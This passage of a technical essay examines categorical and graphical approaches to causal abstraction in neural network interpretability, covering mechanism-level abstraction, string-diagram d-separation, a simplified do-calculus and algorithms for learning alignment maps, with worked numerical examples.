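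Geiger and colleagues also offer what they call a common language, which uses no category theory. It covers approximate fit, cycles and established methods such as path patching, causal scrubbing and steering. Unlike Lorenz and Tull's categorical language, it does not cover random mechanisms or quantum circuits. But interpretability researchers work mostly with deterministic networks and imperfect scores, so the non-categorical language currently covers more of the cases they need.

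## Checking mechanisms instead of interventions

Choosing do-interventions as the queries still leaves many to check, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter kind of abstraction, mechanism-level causal abstraction, which would let a tester check each step of the algorithm once, by itself. They say that the categorical view suggested this idea.

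### Matching each mechanism with a piece of the network

A mechanism-level abstraction is a constructive abstraction in which each high-level mechanism also matches a specific piece of the low-level model. For a high-level variable X, the piece takes in the low-level groups that represent X's parents and produces the group that represents X. Write c_X for the high-level mechanism, F_X for the piece, and τ_Pa(X) for the alignment maps of X's parents. The mechanism and the piece match when

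τ_X ∘ F_X = c_X ∘ τ_Pa(X).

This is the consistency equation again, with a mechanism in place of a query, so matches carry over to any diagram built from mechanisms.

Replacing every box in the high-level diagram with its piece must also give the low-level diagram, both before and after we open any set of high-level variables. The two diagrams must be equal by the rules for string diagrams; giving the same numbers is not enough. Englberger and Dhami's definition, once repaired, turned out to be this notion.

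In the simplest cases, the alignment maps change nothing, and each high-level box unpacks into smaller boxes. For example, we can unpack a random mechanism into a function and a separate source of noise.

### Paths that avoid the parents

Whether the pieces fit together depends on paths in the low-level graph. For each high-level variable X, Lorenz and Tull define α(X) as the set of low-level variables with a path to X's group that avoids the groups of X's parents. The set always includes X's own group. In the rotated adding network, α(O) contains only the output, because every path from a digit to the output passes through u or v. If an extra neuron w carried the first digit directly to the output, α(O) would also contain w and A.

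A grouping is "simple" if α(X) never contains a variable from another high-level variable's group. It is "extra-simple" if α(X) and α(Y) share no members for any two different variables X and Y. Every extra-simple grouping is also simple.

According to Theorem 51, if the rules for diagrams treat all mechanisms as deterministic, a constructive abstraction is mechanism-level exactly when its grouping is simple. If mechanisms may be random, the condition is that the grouping is extra-simple. A forward pass is deterministic, so neural networks only need simple groupings. A third version drops the rule that discarding a mechanism's output is the same as discarding its inputs, and also requires a path to the child's group from every low-level variable that represents a computed parent.

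The theorem also holds in the other direction. If the grouping meets the condition and every mechanism matches its piece, the two models agree under every do-intervention on the high-level variables. A tester can therefore establish this agreement without performing any interventions.

### When two pieces share a step

Example 54 in Lorenz and Tull's paper shows why randomness matters. The low-level model computes Z from an input W, and then computes X and Y from Z. The high-level model leaves out Z and computes X and Y directly from W. The pieces for X and Y must then each contain Z's mechanism, e, so putting them together gives the diagram on the right instead of the one on the left:

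```
  Low-level model         Pieces put together

   X       Y                 X       Y
   |       |                 |       |
 [ c ]   [ d ]             [ c ]   [ d ]
   |       |                 |       |
   +---+---+               [ e ]   [ e ]
       |                     |       |
     [ e ]                   +---+---+
       |                         |
       W                         W
```

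Z belongs to both α(X) and α(Y), so the grouping is not extra-simple. It is still simple, because Z is in no group.

Suppose that Z is a noisy copy of W, correct with probability 0.9, and that X and Y copy Z. In the low-level model X and Y always agree, but in the high-level model each is a separate noisy copy of W, so they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Each high-level mechanism still matches the corresponding part of the low-level model exactly, so a tester who checked only the mechanisms would accept a wrong explanation.

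If Z is instead a fixed function of W, computing it twice gives the same value, so the models agree. The diagrams are equal under the rules for deterministic mechanisms, but still different under the rules that allow for randomness. Englberger and Dhami's theorem failed on a special case of this example, in which Z was constant, and that case is also mechanism-level under the deterministic rules.

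Lorenz and Tull also suggest satisfying the stricter condition by moving Z into W's group. This seems to be a mistake, because W is an input and their definition requires the groups for high-level inputs to contain only low-level inputs. The two models could also give different values for X if we could choose W and Z separately, since X would follow Z in the low-level model and W in the high-level one. Giving Z its own variable in the high-level model would avoid the problem.

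### When a group contains a passenger

In Example 55 the grouping is not even simple. The high-level variable Y has no parents, but part of its low-level group depends on an input X, so no piece of the low-level model can produce the whole group without X.

A small example has the same fault. The low-level model has Y = 1, Y′ = X and Z = X + Y, and the high-level model has only Y = 1 and Z = X + Y. We assign both Y and Y′ to the high-level Y, with an alignment map that does not depend on Y′. The models agree under every do-intervention, so this is a constructive abstraction. But X belongs to α(Y) because of Y′, so the abstraction is not mechanism-level. Removing Y′ from the group assigned to Y fixes the fault.

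Something similar could happen in distributed alignment search. If S received both u and a coordinate that tracks the third digit without affecting the output, patching would work as well as before, but the mechanism check would fail and reveal the extra coordinate.

### Counting the checks

The rotated adding network shows how much work the theorem might save. Lorenz and Tull do not count checks, so the figures here are an original calculation. A tester who tries every do-intervention can leave S alone or set it to any of its 19 values, and likewise for the 10 values of K and the 28 values of O. On all 1,000 inputs this makes

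20 × 11 × 29 × 1,000 = 6,380,000 checks.

Checking the mechanisms takes one check for each combination of parent values. That is 100 checks for S, 10 for K and 190 for O, or 300 in total. Because the grouping is extra-simple, these 300 checks determine the results of all 6,380,000 intervention checks.

The gap widens as the algorithm gets longer. A chain of ten binary variables with a separate binary input has 2 × 3¹⁰ = 118,098 combinations of input and intervention, but only 20 mechanism checks.

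However, the larger figure includes checks that the graph shows are unnecessary. Setting O fixes the output regardless of the other variables, so those interventions need no testing. Setting S makes the first two digits irrelevant, and setting K makes the third irrelevant. If we count only combinations of values that can still affect O, there are 1,000 checks with nothing set, 190 with S set, 1,000 with K set and 190 with both set. The total is 2,380, about eight times as many as the mechanisms need.

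The rest of the saving doesn't require category theory either. For any intervention, we can show that the two models agree by going through the high-level variables in order, parents first. If the intervention sets X, the models agree on X by construction. If it doesn't, they already agree on X's parents, so the match between c_X and F_X makes them agree on X. A simple grouping guarantees that F_X exists and that setting other groups does not interfere with it. This argument is as short as the categorical one, and α(X) is defined entirely by paths in a graph. Lorenz and Tull add a new, precise and checkable condition for when checking mechanisms is enough. This is a practical gain in principle, and category theory led them to it.

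These counts all rely on short lists of values. If u and v can be any real numbers, we have to compare formulas instead, and checking the mechanisms takes three equations while checking the sets of opened variables takes eight. For a trained network with no convenient formulas, a tester would have to sample values either way. The main advantage of checking mechanisms would then be that a failure points to a particular step.

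### Values the network never reaches

A mechanism check over every possible value of the parents' groups includes activations that the network never produces, as does constructive abstraction. Interchange interventions seem to avoid this problem.

Interchange interventions can still combine values that never occur together, as in the four-neuron adding network. This can happen even with the right directions. If the adding network only receives inputs whose third digit equals the first, only 100 of the 190 pairs of values for S and K occur, and S = 0 with K = 9 is not among them. An interchange intervention can still produce this pair by taking S from the source (0, 0, 0) and keeping K from the base (9, 1, 9).

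*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves a geometric version of this point. If a network's usual states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, both (r, 0) and (0, r) are usual states. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Swapping coordinates between usual states can produce a state outside the usual region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The paper also measures such departures in trained models for three common kinds of intervention, including a variant of distributed alignment search.

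The objection applies to both kinds of test, though more strongly to mechanism checks over all values. A tester could restrict those checks to values that a group takes for some input or after a patch earlier in the network. The step-by-step argument would still work for interchange interventions, because it uses the matching equation only at values that arise under them. Lorenz and Tull do not develop this variant, because they define mechanism-level abstraction only for constructive abstractions.

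### Connections that skip layers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, present a harder problem. Each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. An earlier result can therefore reach a later layer without passing through the layers in between.

Consider an algorithm that doubles a number and then adds one, so P = 2X and O = P + 1. A small residual network could carry it out with a stream of two slots that starts as (x, 0). The first layer adds m1 = 2x to the second slot. The second layer adds m2 = −x to the first slot, which clears it. The output is the sum of both slots plus one:

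y = (x + m2) + m1 + 1.

For x = 3, the slots go from (3, 0) to (3, 6) to (0, 6), and the output is 7. If we set m1 to 10, the output is 11, as the algorithm predicts. The same holds for every x and every value of m1, so matching P with m1 gives a constructive abstraction.

It isn't mechanism-level, though. The input x reaches y directly and through m2, bypassing m1, so no piece of the network computes y from m1 alone. α(O) therefore contains x, which belongs to the group for X, so the grouping is not simple.

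One remedy is to assign the whole stream after the first layer to P, with an alignment map that reads only the second slot. Every path from x to y then passes through P's group, and both mechanisms match. However, this requires assigning every part of the stream. If a layer represented several variables, we would have to divide the whole stream among them, whereas distributed alignment search normally leaves some coordinates unassigned.

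Alternatively, we can add an arrow from X to O in the high-level model, even though O's mechanism does not use X. The grouping becomes simple because x now belongs to a parent's group. But a deep network might need such arrows from every variable to every later one, which would make the explanation harder to read and reduce the number of checks saved. In the chain of ten yes-or-no variables, the number of mechanism checks would rise from 20 to 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046.

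In the small network, the failed condition is arguably informative, because the explanation works only as long as m2 cancels x exactly. But the graph records only whether one variable depends on another, not how strongly, so even a connection with a negligible weight can break the condition. Training rarely makes weights exactly zero, so most groupings in a trained transformer would probably fail without one of the two remedies.

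### Evidence from trained networks

Lorenz and Tull leave open whether most abstractions of practical interest are mechanism-level, and whether we should expect every good abstraction to be. They point out that Beckers and Halpern's main examples are mechanism-level, including the one with 99 voters. But these examples start from a known model and group its variables in a straightforward way. This tends to give each high-level mechanism its own part of the low-level model, whereas training a neural network doesn't guarantee such a division.

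Lorenz and Tull's conference abstract presents the notion as a mathematical result and reports no experiments. Nobody seems to have published a test of it on a trained network since they released the full paper in February 2026. The closest later theoretical work, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), extends constructive abstraction in a different direction, by translating interventions that change mechanisms as well as those that set variables. It uses ordinary causal-model notation.

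The closest experiment is older and draws on program analysis instead of category theory. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) divide a network and its proposed explanation into the same number of consecutive components. One of their tests compares each component of the explanation with the corresponding part of the network, starting from the network's own activations. This test is close to the matching equation for mechanisms, except that it uses only ordinary inputs and tolerates a measured error rate.

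They trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be made true. Their explanation is that the first layer reads the formula into clauses, and that 34 neurons in the second layer then respond to particular true-or-false assignments that satisfy it. They tried two descriptions of these neurons, one with simple rules and one with decision trees. The error rates below are upper bounds with 95% confidence:

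| Description of the neurons | Predicts the neurons' on-off pattern wrongly | Changes the output when it replaces the network's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 31% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18% | 1.3% |

The simple rules preserve the output better but describe the neurons less accurately. They would have scored higher on a test of outputs alone, so checking components can reveal errors that output tests miss.

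The result also depends on how finely one compares activations. Palumbo and colleagues tested an existing explanation of a network for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). One component matched perfectly when they treated states with the same later effects as equal, but the bound on its error rate was 100% when they rounded values to one decimal place.

Palumbo and colleagues warn that small errors in separate components can compound, so they also test longer stretches of the network. Theorem 51 assumes that every match is exact, so it doesn't account for compounding errors. The tests by Palumbo and colleagues don't establish how the network behaves under do-interventions, which Theorem 51 would establish if its conditions held.

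## The objection that the formalism restates known graphical results

Sceptics can accept that the categorical definitions are correct and still ask what they add. The string diagrams of causal models correspond one to one with directed acyclic graphs, so any categorical theorem about an ordinary causal model should translate into a statement about graphs. If researchers already knew that statement, the theorem lets them infer nothing new, and sceptics conclude that restating it in categorical terms has no benefit.

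Lorenz and Tull come close to raising this objection themselves in their 2023 paper, where they ask why anyone should care about an elegant representation when algorithms already solve many problems of causal inference. They don't develop the objection, but several papers in the categorical literature support it by stating which known result they reproduce. For interpretability, a sceptic can also add that much of the graphical theory is about predicting the effects of interventions that nobody can carry out, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can intervene and observe the effects.

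### A box for every factor

Diagram surgery is the easiest case to check. Jacobs and colleagues extend their smoking example with a third observed variable, tar in the lungs. Smoking S affects cancer C only through tar T, while a hidden factor H may affect both smoking and cancer. The joint distribution has one factor for each variable:

P(h, s, t, c) = P(h) · P(s | h) · P(t | s) · P(c | t, h).

Pearl's truncated factorisation, the standard formula for a do-intervention, deletes the factor for the variable that we set:

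P(h, t, c | do(s)) = P(h) · P(t | s) · P(c | t, h).

Each factor is a box in the string diagram, and surgery deletes the box for S. The only difference from Pearl's formula is that surgery then feeds in a uniform distribution for S, as a randomised trial would, instead of fixing its value. Looking only at the people the trial assigned to smoke gives the same answer as setting S to "smoker".

Because H is hidden, we can't evaluate the second formula directly. We have only the observed probabilities, which Jacobs and colleagues invented for the example:

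| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker, no tar | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Non-smoker, tar | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smoker, no tar | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Smoker, tar | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In these data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers have cancer. To remove the influence of H, Jacobs and colleagues split the distribution into P(t | s) and a "comb", a process with a gap that another process fits into. The comb takes in T and produces S and C. Cutting the wire between the two pieces and feeding in a random S gives cancer rates of 54% for smokers and 25% for non-smokers, so smoking still raises the cancer rate in this example, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

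Pearl's older front-door formula gives the same result:

P(c | do(s)) = Σₜ P(t | s) · Σₛ′ P(s′) · P(c | s′, t).

The inner sum is the chance of cancer at a given level of tar, averaged over smokers and non-smokers. It comes to 0.23 without tar and 0.76 with it. Since 59% of smokers have tar, the formula gives 0.41 × 0.23 + 0.59 × 0.76 = 0.54 for smokers. The comb performs the same multiplications.

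Jacobs and colleagues write that their proof "mimics" a construction by Tian and Pearl from 2002. Their general theorem gives a condition under which observed data determine the effect of intervening on one variable. If every hidden variable has no parents and exactly two observed children, this condition is the same as Tian and Pearl's. The theorem is slightly more general because it also covers other arrangements of hidden variables. But Jacobs and colleagues prove only that their condition is sufficient, while Tian and Pearl's is also necessary.

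### Independence as disconnection

A second case concerns d-separation, a test that uses a causal graph to find which variables must be independent once we know the values of certain others. In the usual version, we examine every path between X and Y. Knowing the variables in a set Z blocks a path if the path contains

- a chain → M → or a fork ← M → whose middle variable M is in Z, or
- a collider → M ← where neither M nor any of its descendants is in Z.

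If Z blocks every path, it d-separates X from Y.

Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, replace this rule with three steps on the string diagram. We discard every output except X, Y and Z, which also removes any box that no longer leads to an output. We then delete the wires for Z and check whether X and Y are still connected. For a chain, with time running upwards, this gives:

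```
  Chain X → Z → Y             Z deleted

  X       Z     Y             X             Y
  |       |     |             |             |
  |       |   [ y ]           |           [ y ]
  |       |     |             |
  |       +-----+             |
  |       |                   |
  |     [ z ]                 |     [ z ]
  |       |                   |       |
  +-------+                   +-------+
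  |                           |
[ x ]                       [ x ]
```

Deleting Z leaves Y's box by itself, so X and Y are independent once we know Z. The usual rule gives the same answer because Z is the middle of the chain. A collider behaves in the opposite way:

```
  Collider X → Z ← Y          Z deleted                 Z discarded

  X       Z       Y           X               Y         X       Y
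  |       |       |           |               |         |       |
  |     [ z ]     |           |     [ z ]     |         |       |
  |     |   |     |           |     |   |     |         |       |
  +-----+   +-----+           +-----+   +-----+         |       |
  |               |           |               |         |       |
[ x ]           [ y ]       [ x ]           [ y ]     [ x ]   [ y ]
```

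If we know Z, we delete its wire, but the box for Z stays and connects X to Y. If we don't know Z, we discard it, the box disappears, and X and Y are no longer connected.

The adding procedure, where S = A + B and O = S + K, contains both patterns. If the digits are random, A helps to predict O until we know S. A and B are independent until we learn that S is 3, after which A = 1 implies B = 2. Learning O can have the same effect. For example, if O is 27, all three digits are 9. The usual rule needs its clause about descendants to cover this case. The diagram needs no extra clause, because the box for S has to stay whenever O does.

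This version is easier to remember, but Fritz and Klingler prove that it always agrees with the usual one for directed acyclic graphs. They also point out that it is close to another established test. In that test, one drops the irrelevant variables, joins the parents of every common child, removes the arrowheads, deletes Z, and checks whether X and Y are connected. The string diagram makes joining parents unnecessary because a box already connects its inputs.

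Fritz and Klingler's main theorem establishes that a distribution fits a causal structure exactly when it has all the independences that d-separation predicts, provided that every variable is observed and no box appears twice. A single proof covers finite, Gaussian, continuous and mixed variables, as well as models that specify only which outcomes are possible. Earlier work had already treated continuous variables, so the new contributions are the common proof and the extension to models without probabilities.

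The theorem also allows boxes with several outputs. Suppose one box produces Z1 and Z2 together, X depends on Z1, and Y depends on Z2. An ordinary graph can describe the same distributions with an arrow from Z1 to Z2, because P(z1, z2) = P(z1) · P(z2 | z1). But the arrow wrongly implies that setting Z1 would change Z2. Fritz and Klingler concede that graphs can handle this case with workarounds, and claim only that string diagrams don't need them.

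The theorem adds little to our understanding of a forward pass. In the category of sets and functions, "X is independent of Y given Z" means we can compute X from Z alone. If the input of a network reaches the output only through one hidden layer, the theorem implies that the layer determines the output, which we already know from running the network.

### A do-calculus with simpler conditions

Not every categorical theorem about ordinary causal models is an old one. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting probabilities under interventions, ideally until no interventions remain. Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus*, studied the string diagrams that lead from the variables we set to the ones we observe, and asked when such a diagram splits into simpler ones. Their answers give three rules with simpler conditions. For single variables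 Y and Z, with X already set, the rules are:

| What the rule allows | Equation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore an intervention | P(y \| do(x), do(z)) = P(y \| do(x)) | X blocks every directed path from Z to Y |
| Replace an intervention with an observation | P(y \| do(x), do(z)) = P(y \| do(x), z) | X blocks every directed path from Y to Z and every link through a common cause |
| Ignore an observation | P(y \| do(x), z) = P(y \| do(x)) | Both conditions above |

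Pearl's versions allow an extra set of observed variables on both sides of each equation, and their conditions use d-separation in edited copies of the graph. Without the extra set, colliders no longer matter.

Each of the new rules is a special case of Pearl's, but Yin and Zhang show that together they are as strong as the full calculus. Take a variable V with parents pa, and let nd be all the variables that V does not affect, including its parents. Then

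P(v | nd) = P(v | do(nd)) = P(v | do(pa)) = P(v | pa).

The outer steps replace interventions with observations, or the reverse. The middle step drops interventions that can reach V only through its parents. V is therefore independent of the other variables in nd given its parents, and the joint distribution has one factor per variable. Repeating the argument after an intervention gives the truncated factorisation, from which the full do-calculus follows.

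Yin and Zhang's simpler rules are the best evidence against the claim that categorical theorems only repeat known ones. Their proof of equivalence uses ordinary probability, but they found the rules by asking which causal relations a string diagram can express. They also suspect that the rules would extend more easily to graphs that represent several causal structures at once, which would be a new inference if somebody proved it.

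Until then, the simpler rules lead to exactly the same conclusions as Pearl's. Both calculi also require every combination of values to have positive probability. A forward pass doesn't meet this requirement, since it never produces S = 9 from A = 1 and B = 2.

### Reasoning about groups of variables

Grouping variables is closer to causal abstraction. Suppose we measure tar separately in each lung and don't know how the measurements influence each other. In 2023 Anand, Ribeiro, Tian and Bareinboim proved that we can treat such a pair as one variable, draw a graph of the groups, and apply the do-calculus to that graph. The conclusions hold regardless of the arrows inside each group. The front-door formula therefore still works, with t standing for a pair of measurements.

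Englberger and Dhami generalise this to abstractions that also delete variables. They start from a separation in the simplified graph and use Fritz and Klingler's result to turn it into a disconnected diagram. A functor sends disconnected diagrams to disconnected diagrams, so the separation also holds in the detailed graph. They then complete the proof by applying Pearl's ordinary rule to the detailed graph. The inference about interventions therefore comes from the existing calculus, after the categorical part has transferred the separation condition to the detailed graph.

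The proof also depends on Englberger and Dhami's Proposition 3.1, whose proof repeats the mistaken step from Proposition 2.1, that boxes stack in only one way. The do-calculus theorem still holds because defining the functor only requires choosing a low-level diagram for each high-level box. Under Englberger and Dhami's restriction on deletion, merging and deleting never put one low-level box into two of these diagrams. A lemma in Lorenz and Tull's 2026 paper then guarantees that the combined diagram is the right one.

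We can also obtain the generalisation without category theory. We first remove the deleted variables by latent projection, the standard way to drop variables from a causal graph while keeping track of the connections they created, and then apply the 2023 theorem to the groups. Englberger and Dhami's graph may contain a few more arrows than the resulting graph, but extra arrows only make a separation harder to establish, so the conclusions remain valid. If we judge by whether a result can be restated in ordinary notation, the credit here belongs to graph theory.

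Grouping variables can lose information needed to work out a causal effect. If we group tar with cancer in the smoking example, the graph has an arrow from smoking to the group and a hidden common cause of both. We can't work out the effect of smoking from that graph, although we can from the original. *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (2021) describes a type of group, the transit cluster, and gives conditions under which it avoids this loss, along with an algorithm that finds every transit cluster in a graph. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) shows that these conditions are not always enough for a wider class of groups.

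Other authors have dealt with cycles. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) presents a do-calculus for groups that may influence each other in both directions. It also proves a converse, that whenever a rule does not apply, some detailed graph compatible with the groups violates the corresponding equation. These papers state their results in terms of graphs and separation, and they have gone further on grouped variables than the categorical work has.

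### Merging and deleting

Englberger and Dhami build every simplified graph from two operations: merging two variables and deleting a variable. Their alignment maps can then merge values. Geiger and colleagues decompose any alignment into three operations that closely match these.

The main difference is that Englberger and Dhami permit deleting a variable only if it has at most one child, whereas Geiger and colleagues can drop any set of variables. The restriction makes sense when mechanisms are random, because deleting a noisy variable with two children would remove the correlation between them. In a deterministic network the restriction is unnecessary, and it would block most deletions because a neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer.

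They illustrate their operations with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

Y1 = max(0, x1 − x2),  Y2 = max(0, x2 − x1),  Y3 = x1 + x2,  output = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)/2.

Geiger and colleagues drop Y3, merge Y1 and Y2, and then merge values so that the new variable records only which number is larger. The final model reads "find out which number is larger, then output it". They say that each model in this sequence is a constructive abstraction of the previous one.

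The last step fails, however. On the base (1, 7) the network has Y1 = 0 and Y2 = 6, and on the source (5, 2) it has Y1 = 3 and Y2 = 0. Patching both values from the source into the base gives an output of (3 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5.5. The final model predicts 1, because the patched variable indicates that the first number is larger. The network's output depends on the size of the difference as well as its sign, and merging the values discards the size.

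Englberger and Dhami's definition would also reject this step, using the same equation between the network's output and the model's. Someone using either notation could have caught the mistake with one numerical example, and neither makes that example easier to find.

### Generality, shorter proofs and teaching

Advocates can reply that generality is itself valuable, because one proof about Markov categories applies in many settings. This benefits researchers who work in several of those settings, but interpretability researchers mostly work in one, that of deterministic functions of real numbers, which ordinary causal models already describe.

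Categorical proofs can also be shorter, partly because the difficult work moves into proving that each setting satisfies the axioms. Fritz and Klingler describe the machinery of measure theory as hidden inside the proofs of the axioms. This is sensible when many theorems share the axioms, but it saves little for a single theorem about a forward pass. Mechanism-level abstraction is the better candidate for a result that was not already apparent from graphs.

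Lorenz and Tull give three answers to their question about elegant representations. The right language has often helped science to progress, people still reason through examples with pen and paper, and diagrams may be easier to teach. They hope that causal reasoning will become part of every scientific education, perhaps even at school. Comparing the two d-separation tests makes the claim about teaching plausible, because cutting wires replaces a rule that has several cases. We would need a classroom trial, rather than worked examples, to find out whether students then make fewer mistakes.

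### What the ZX-calculus had

Lorenz and Tull also mention the ZX-calculus, a diagrammatic language for quantum circuits that, they write, industry now uses widely. The ZX-calculus shows that a translation can be useful even if it allows no new inferences in principle. Every ZX-diagram represents a matrix, so anyone could check an equation between diagrams by multiplying matrices. But the matrix for a 20-qubit circuit has about a million (2²⁰) rows and as many columns, while the diagram is about as large as the circuit.

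The rules of the calculus let a program simplify the diagram. Under one rule, connected nodes of the same colour fuse and their angles add. A T gate, one of the operations that need the most resources on many planned error-corrected quantum computers, is a node with an angle of 45 degrees. Suppose a qubit passes through a T gate, then controls an operation on another qubit, and then passes through a second T gate. The controlling point is a node of the same colour, so the two T gates can fuse across it into a 90-degree gate that needs fewer resources, and the circuit does the same job without any T gates.

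Aleks Kissinger, one of the inventors of diagram surgery, and John van de Wetering automated such simplifications in 2019. On most of their benchmark circuits, their program matched or beat earlier methods that use no extra qubits, in some cases reducing the number of T gates by up to 50% more. It could also check that the simplified circuit was equivalent to the original.

The rules for causal string diagrams do much less than those of the ZX-calculus. They let us copy, discard or move a mechanism, but not simplify the weights inside it. The ZX-calculus has rules for the angles that make up a gate, and a program can apply them thousands of times without a person choosing each step.

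Quantum programmers also agree on what to minimize, the number of T gates, and each rewrite preserves the circuit's behaviour exactly. Interpretability researchers can use interchange-intervention accuracy to measure how well an explanation fits a network, but they have no comparable measure of how much easier the explanation makes the network to understand. And because a useful explanation leaves things out, a rewriting system for trained networks would need rules that track the error each step introduces.

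## Methods derived from categorical definitions

The ZX-calculus became useful once a program could apply its rules. Researchers have also built programs on categorical definitions of abstraction and interpretation. Some learn the alignment maps between two causal models, and others rewrite a network in a shorter form. These programs are the strongest evidence that the definitions are useful in practice, provided that some step in the programs depends on category theory.

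### Learning alignment maps from several interventions

Eigil Rischel's 2020 definition of an abstraction between finite causal models has three parts: a set of relevant low-level variables, an assignment of each of these to a high-level variable, and, for each high-level variable, an alignment map that is surjective, meaning it reaches all the variable's values. The definition does not require the two models to agree. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), which still uses it, points out that any surjective map is allowed, so researchers need a separate measure of error. Rischel's measure is the worst-case Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sides of the consistency equation.

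Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, turned this measure into a training objective. They assume that both causal models are known and that researchers have already matched the variables, so only the maps between values are missing. Each choice of variables to set and variables to observe gives one consistency equation, and the same map can appear in several equations. Their algorithm makes the largest error as small as possible:

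1. Write each alignment map as a matrix of 0s and 1s, then let the entries take any value in between.
2. Compute each column from unrestricted weights with a softmax, whose temperature setting pushes the entries towards 0 or 1.
3. Add a penalty for every high-level value that no low-level value reaches.
4. Adjust all the weights together by gradient descent, and repeat from several starting points.

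Trying every map is feasible only for tiny models. Suppose we want to match the procedure for adding three digits with a model that records only whether S, K and O are odd or even. S has 19 values, so there are 2¹⁹ − 2 = 524,286 surjective maps for S alone. K has 10 values and O has 28, so there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ combinations of the three maps.

Zennaro and colleagues tested the algorithm on four toy problems with between 4 and 432 combinations, few enough to find the best one by trying them all. They compared it with solving each equation independently and with solving the equations in sequence, keeping each map fixed once learned:

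| Method | Distance from the best maps | Largest remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| In sequence | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Joint | 0.85 | 0.24 |

The joint method did best on average, although the results varied widely. It took about twice as long as the independent one.

Zennaro and colleagues also applied their method to data from two laboratories, in France and Warwick, that study how to coat battery electrodes. The learned maps translated the Warwick measurements into the terms of the French model. They then predicted the coating's mass at a machine setting missing from the French training data. Adding the translated measurements reduced the mean squared error from 1.86 to 0.22. But the Warwick data included the missing setting, so much of the improvement probably came from having any data for that setting. The learned map for the machine setting was also close to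 diagonal, meaning that it mostly paired equal settings, so a person could have written it by hand.

None of the four steps needs category theory. The consistency equation is an equation between matrix products, and the rest is standard machine learning. Rischel's choice of distance has a categorical motive, since it makes errors add up when abstractions are chained, but this algorithm learns only one abstraction, so another suitable distance could have worked as well. The definition was convenient because it separates the matching of variables from the matching of values, as does the ordinary definition of constructive abstraction.

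### The semantic embedding principle

The 2023 algorithm needs two fully specified causal models, which scientists rarely have. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only observational data from each system and knowledge of at least part of the grouping of variables. It does not require a causal graph, interventions or paired samples. The paper defines a causal model as a functor from a category with two objects and one arrow between them. The functor maps one object to the distribution of the noise, the other to the distribution of the variables, and the arrow to the functions that turn noise into variables. An abstraction is again a natural transformation.

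Their semantic embedding principle is that if we translate a high-level state into the low-level model and then abstract it back, we must recover the original state. Abstracting a low-level state and translating it back may still lose detail. For linear abstractions, they write the alignment map as a matrix Vᵀ and require

VᵀV = I,

which means that the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1. If both systems have Gaussian data with mean zero and covariance matrices Σ_L and Σ_H, the objective is to minimise

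trace((VᵀΣ_L V)⁻¹ Σ_H) + log det(VᵀΣ_L V).

Up to a constant, this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the high-level distribution and the translated low-level one. D'Acunto and colleagues give three algorithms for minimising it. The most reliable, CLinSEPAL, repeatedly carries out these steps:

1. Improve the entries of V, using a simpler convex approximation of the objective.
2. Improve the grouping of variables in the same way, where it is uncertain.
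3. Find the nearest matrices that satisfy the constraints on V and on the grouping.
4. Measure how far the results of the previous steps disagree, and stop when the disagreement is small enough.

All three algorithms brought the distributions close together on synthetic models with a known grouping of 12 low-level variables into 2, 4 or 6 high-level ones. The learned maps came close to the true ones for 4 and 6 high-level variables but not for 2, where many different maps fit the data. When D'Acunto and colleagues reduced 4 variables to 2 and hid part of the grouping, only CLinSEPAL consistently returned separate groups. They also reduced brain recordings from 45 regions of one person's left hemisphere to 14 or 8 larger units. They simulated the high-level data by applying their own map to the recordings. CLinSEPAL recovered that map for the 14 units, but made mistakes for the 8 units when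 much of the grouping was uncertain.

The principle does not imply the constraint on V. Any linear map that reaches every high-level state satisfies the principle. For example, the sum of two variables does, because we can translate a total t into the pair (t/2, t/2) and add the halves to get t back. But the row (1, 1) has length √2, so the constraint excludes the sum and allows only the sum divided by √2. D'Acunto and colleagues justify the constraint by saying that it preserves the geometry of the high-level space and keeps the optimisation numerically stable, which are sensible reasons but come from linear algebra rather than from the principle.

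The restriction also affects their quick test for whether an abstraction can exist, which requires the eigenvalues of Σ_H to lie within the range of those of Σ_L. For two independent variables with variance 1, both eigenvalues of Σ_L are 1. The sum of the variables has variance 2, so the test rules it out, although a sum is one of the most natural abstractions. To pass the test, a user would first have to rescale the high-level variable.

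Matching observational distributions also doesn't guarantee that two models agree under interventions. Suppose X causes Y in the low-level model and Y causes X in the high-level one, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 in both. Mapping each variable to itself makes the distributions identical, so the objective reaches its minimum. Yet setting X to 2 raises the average of Y to 1 in the low-level model and leaves it at 0 in the high-level one. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that only the true abstraction guarantees agreement under interventions, and that their objective may have other solutions.

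These limits are acceptable to a neuroscientist who cannot intervene on most of a living brain. Interpretability researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like, so by using this method they would give up their best evidence, the results of those interventions. Distributed alignment search uses such results to learn its orthogonal matrix.

### Using composition to skip work

Unlike the two algorithms above, a later one uses the fact that abstractions compose. *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) replaces the single true causal model with a network of agents, each with its own model. It connects the models with sheaves, which attach data to the points and links of a network and specify how to compare the data across each link. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) develops a version in which every link is a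 linear abstraction, and gives an algorithm for finding the links.
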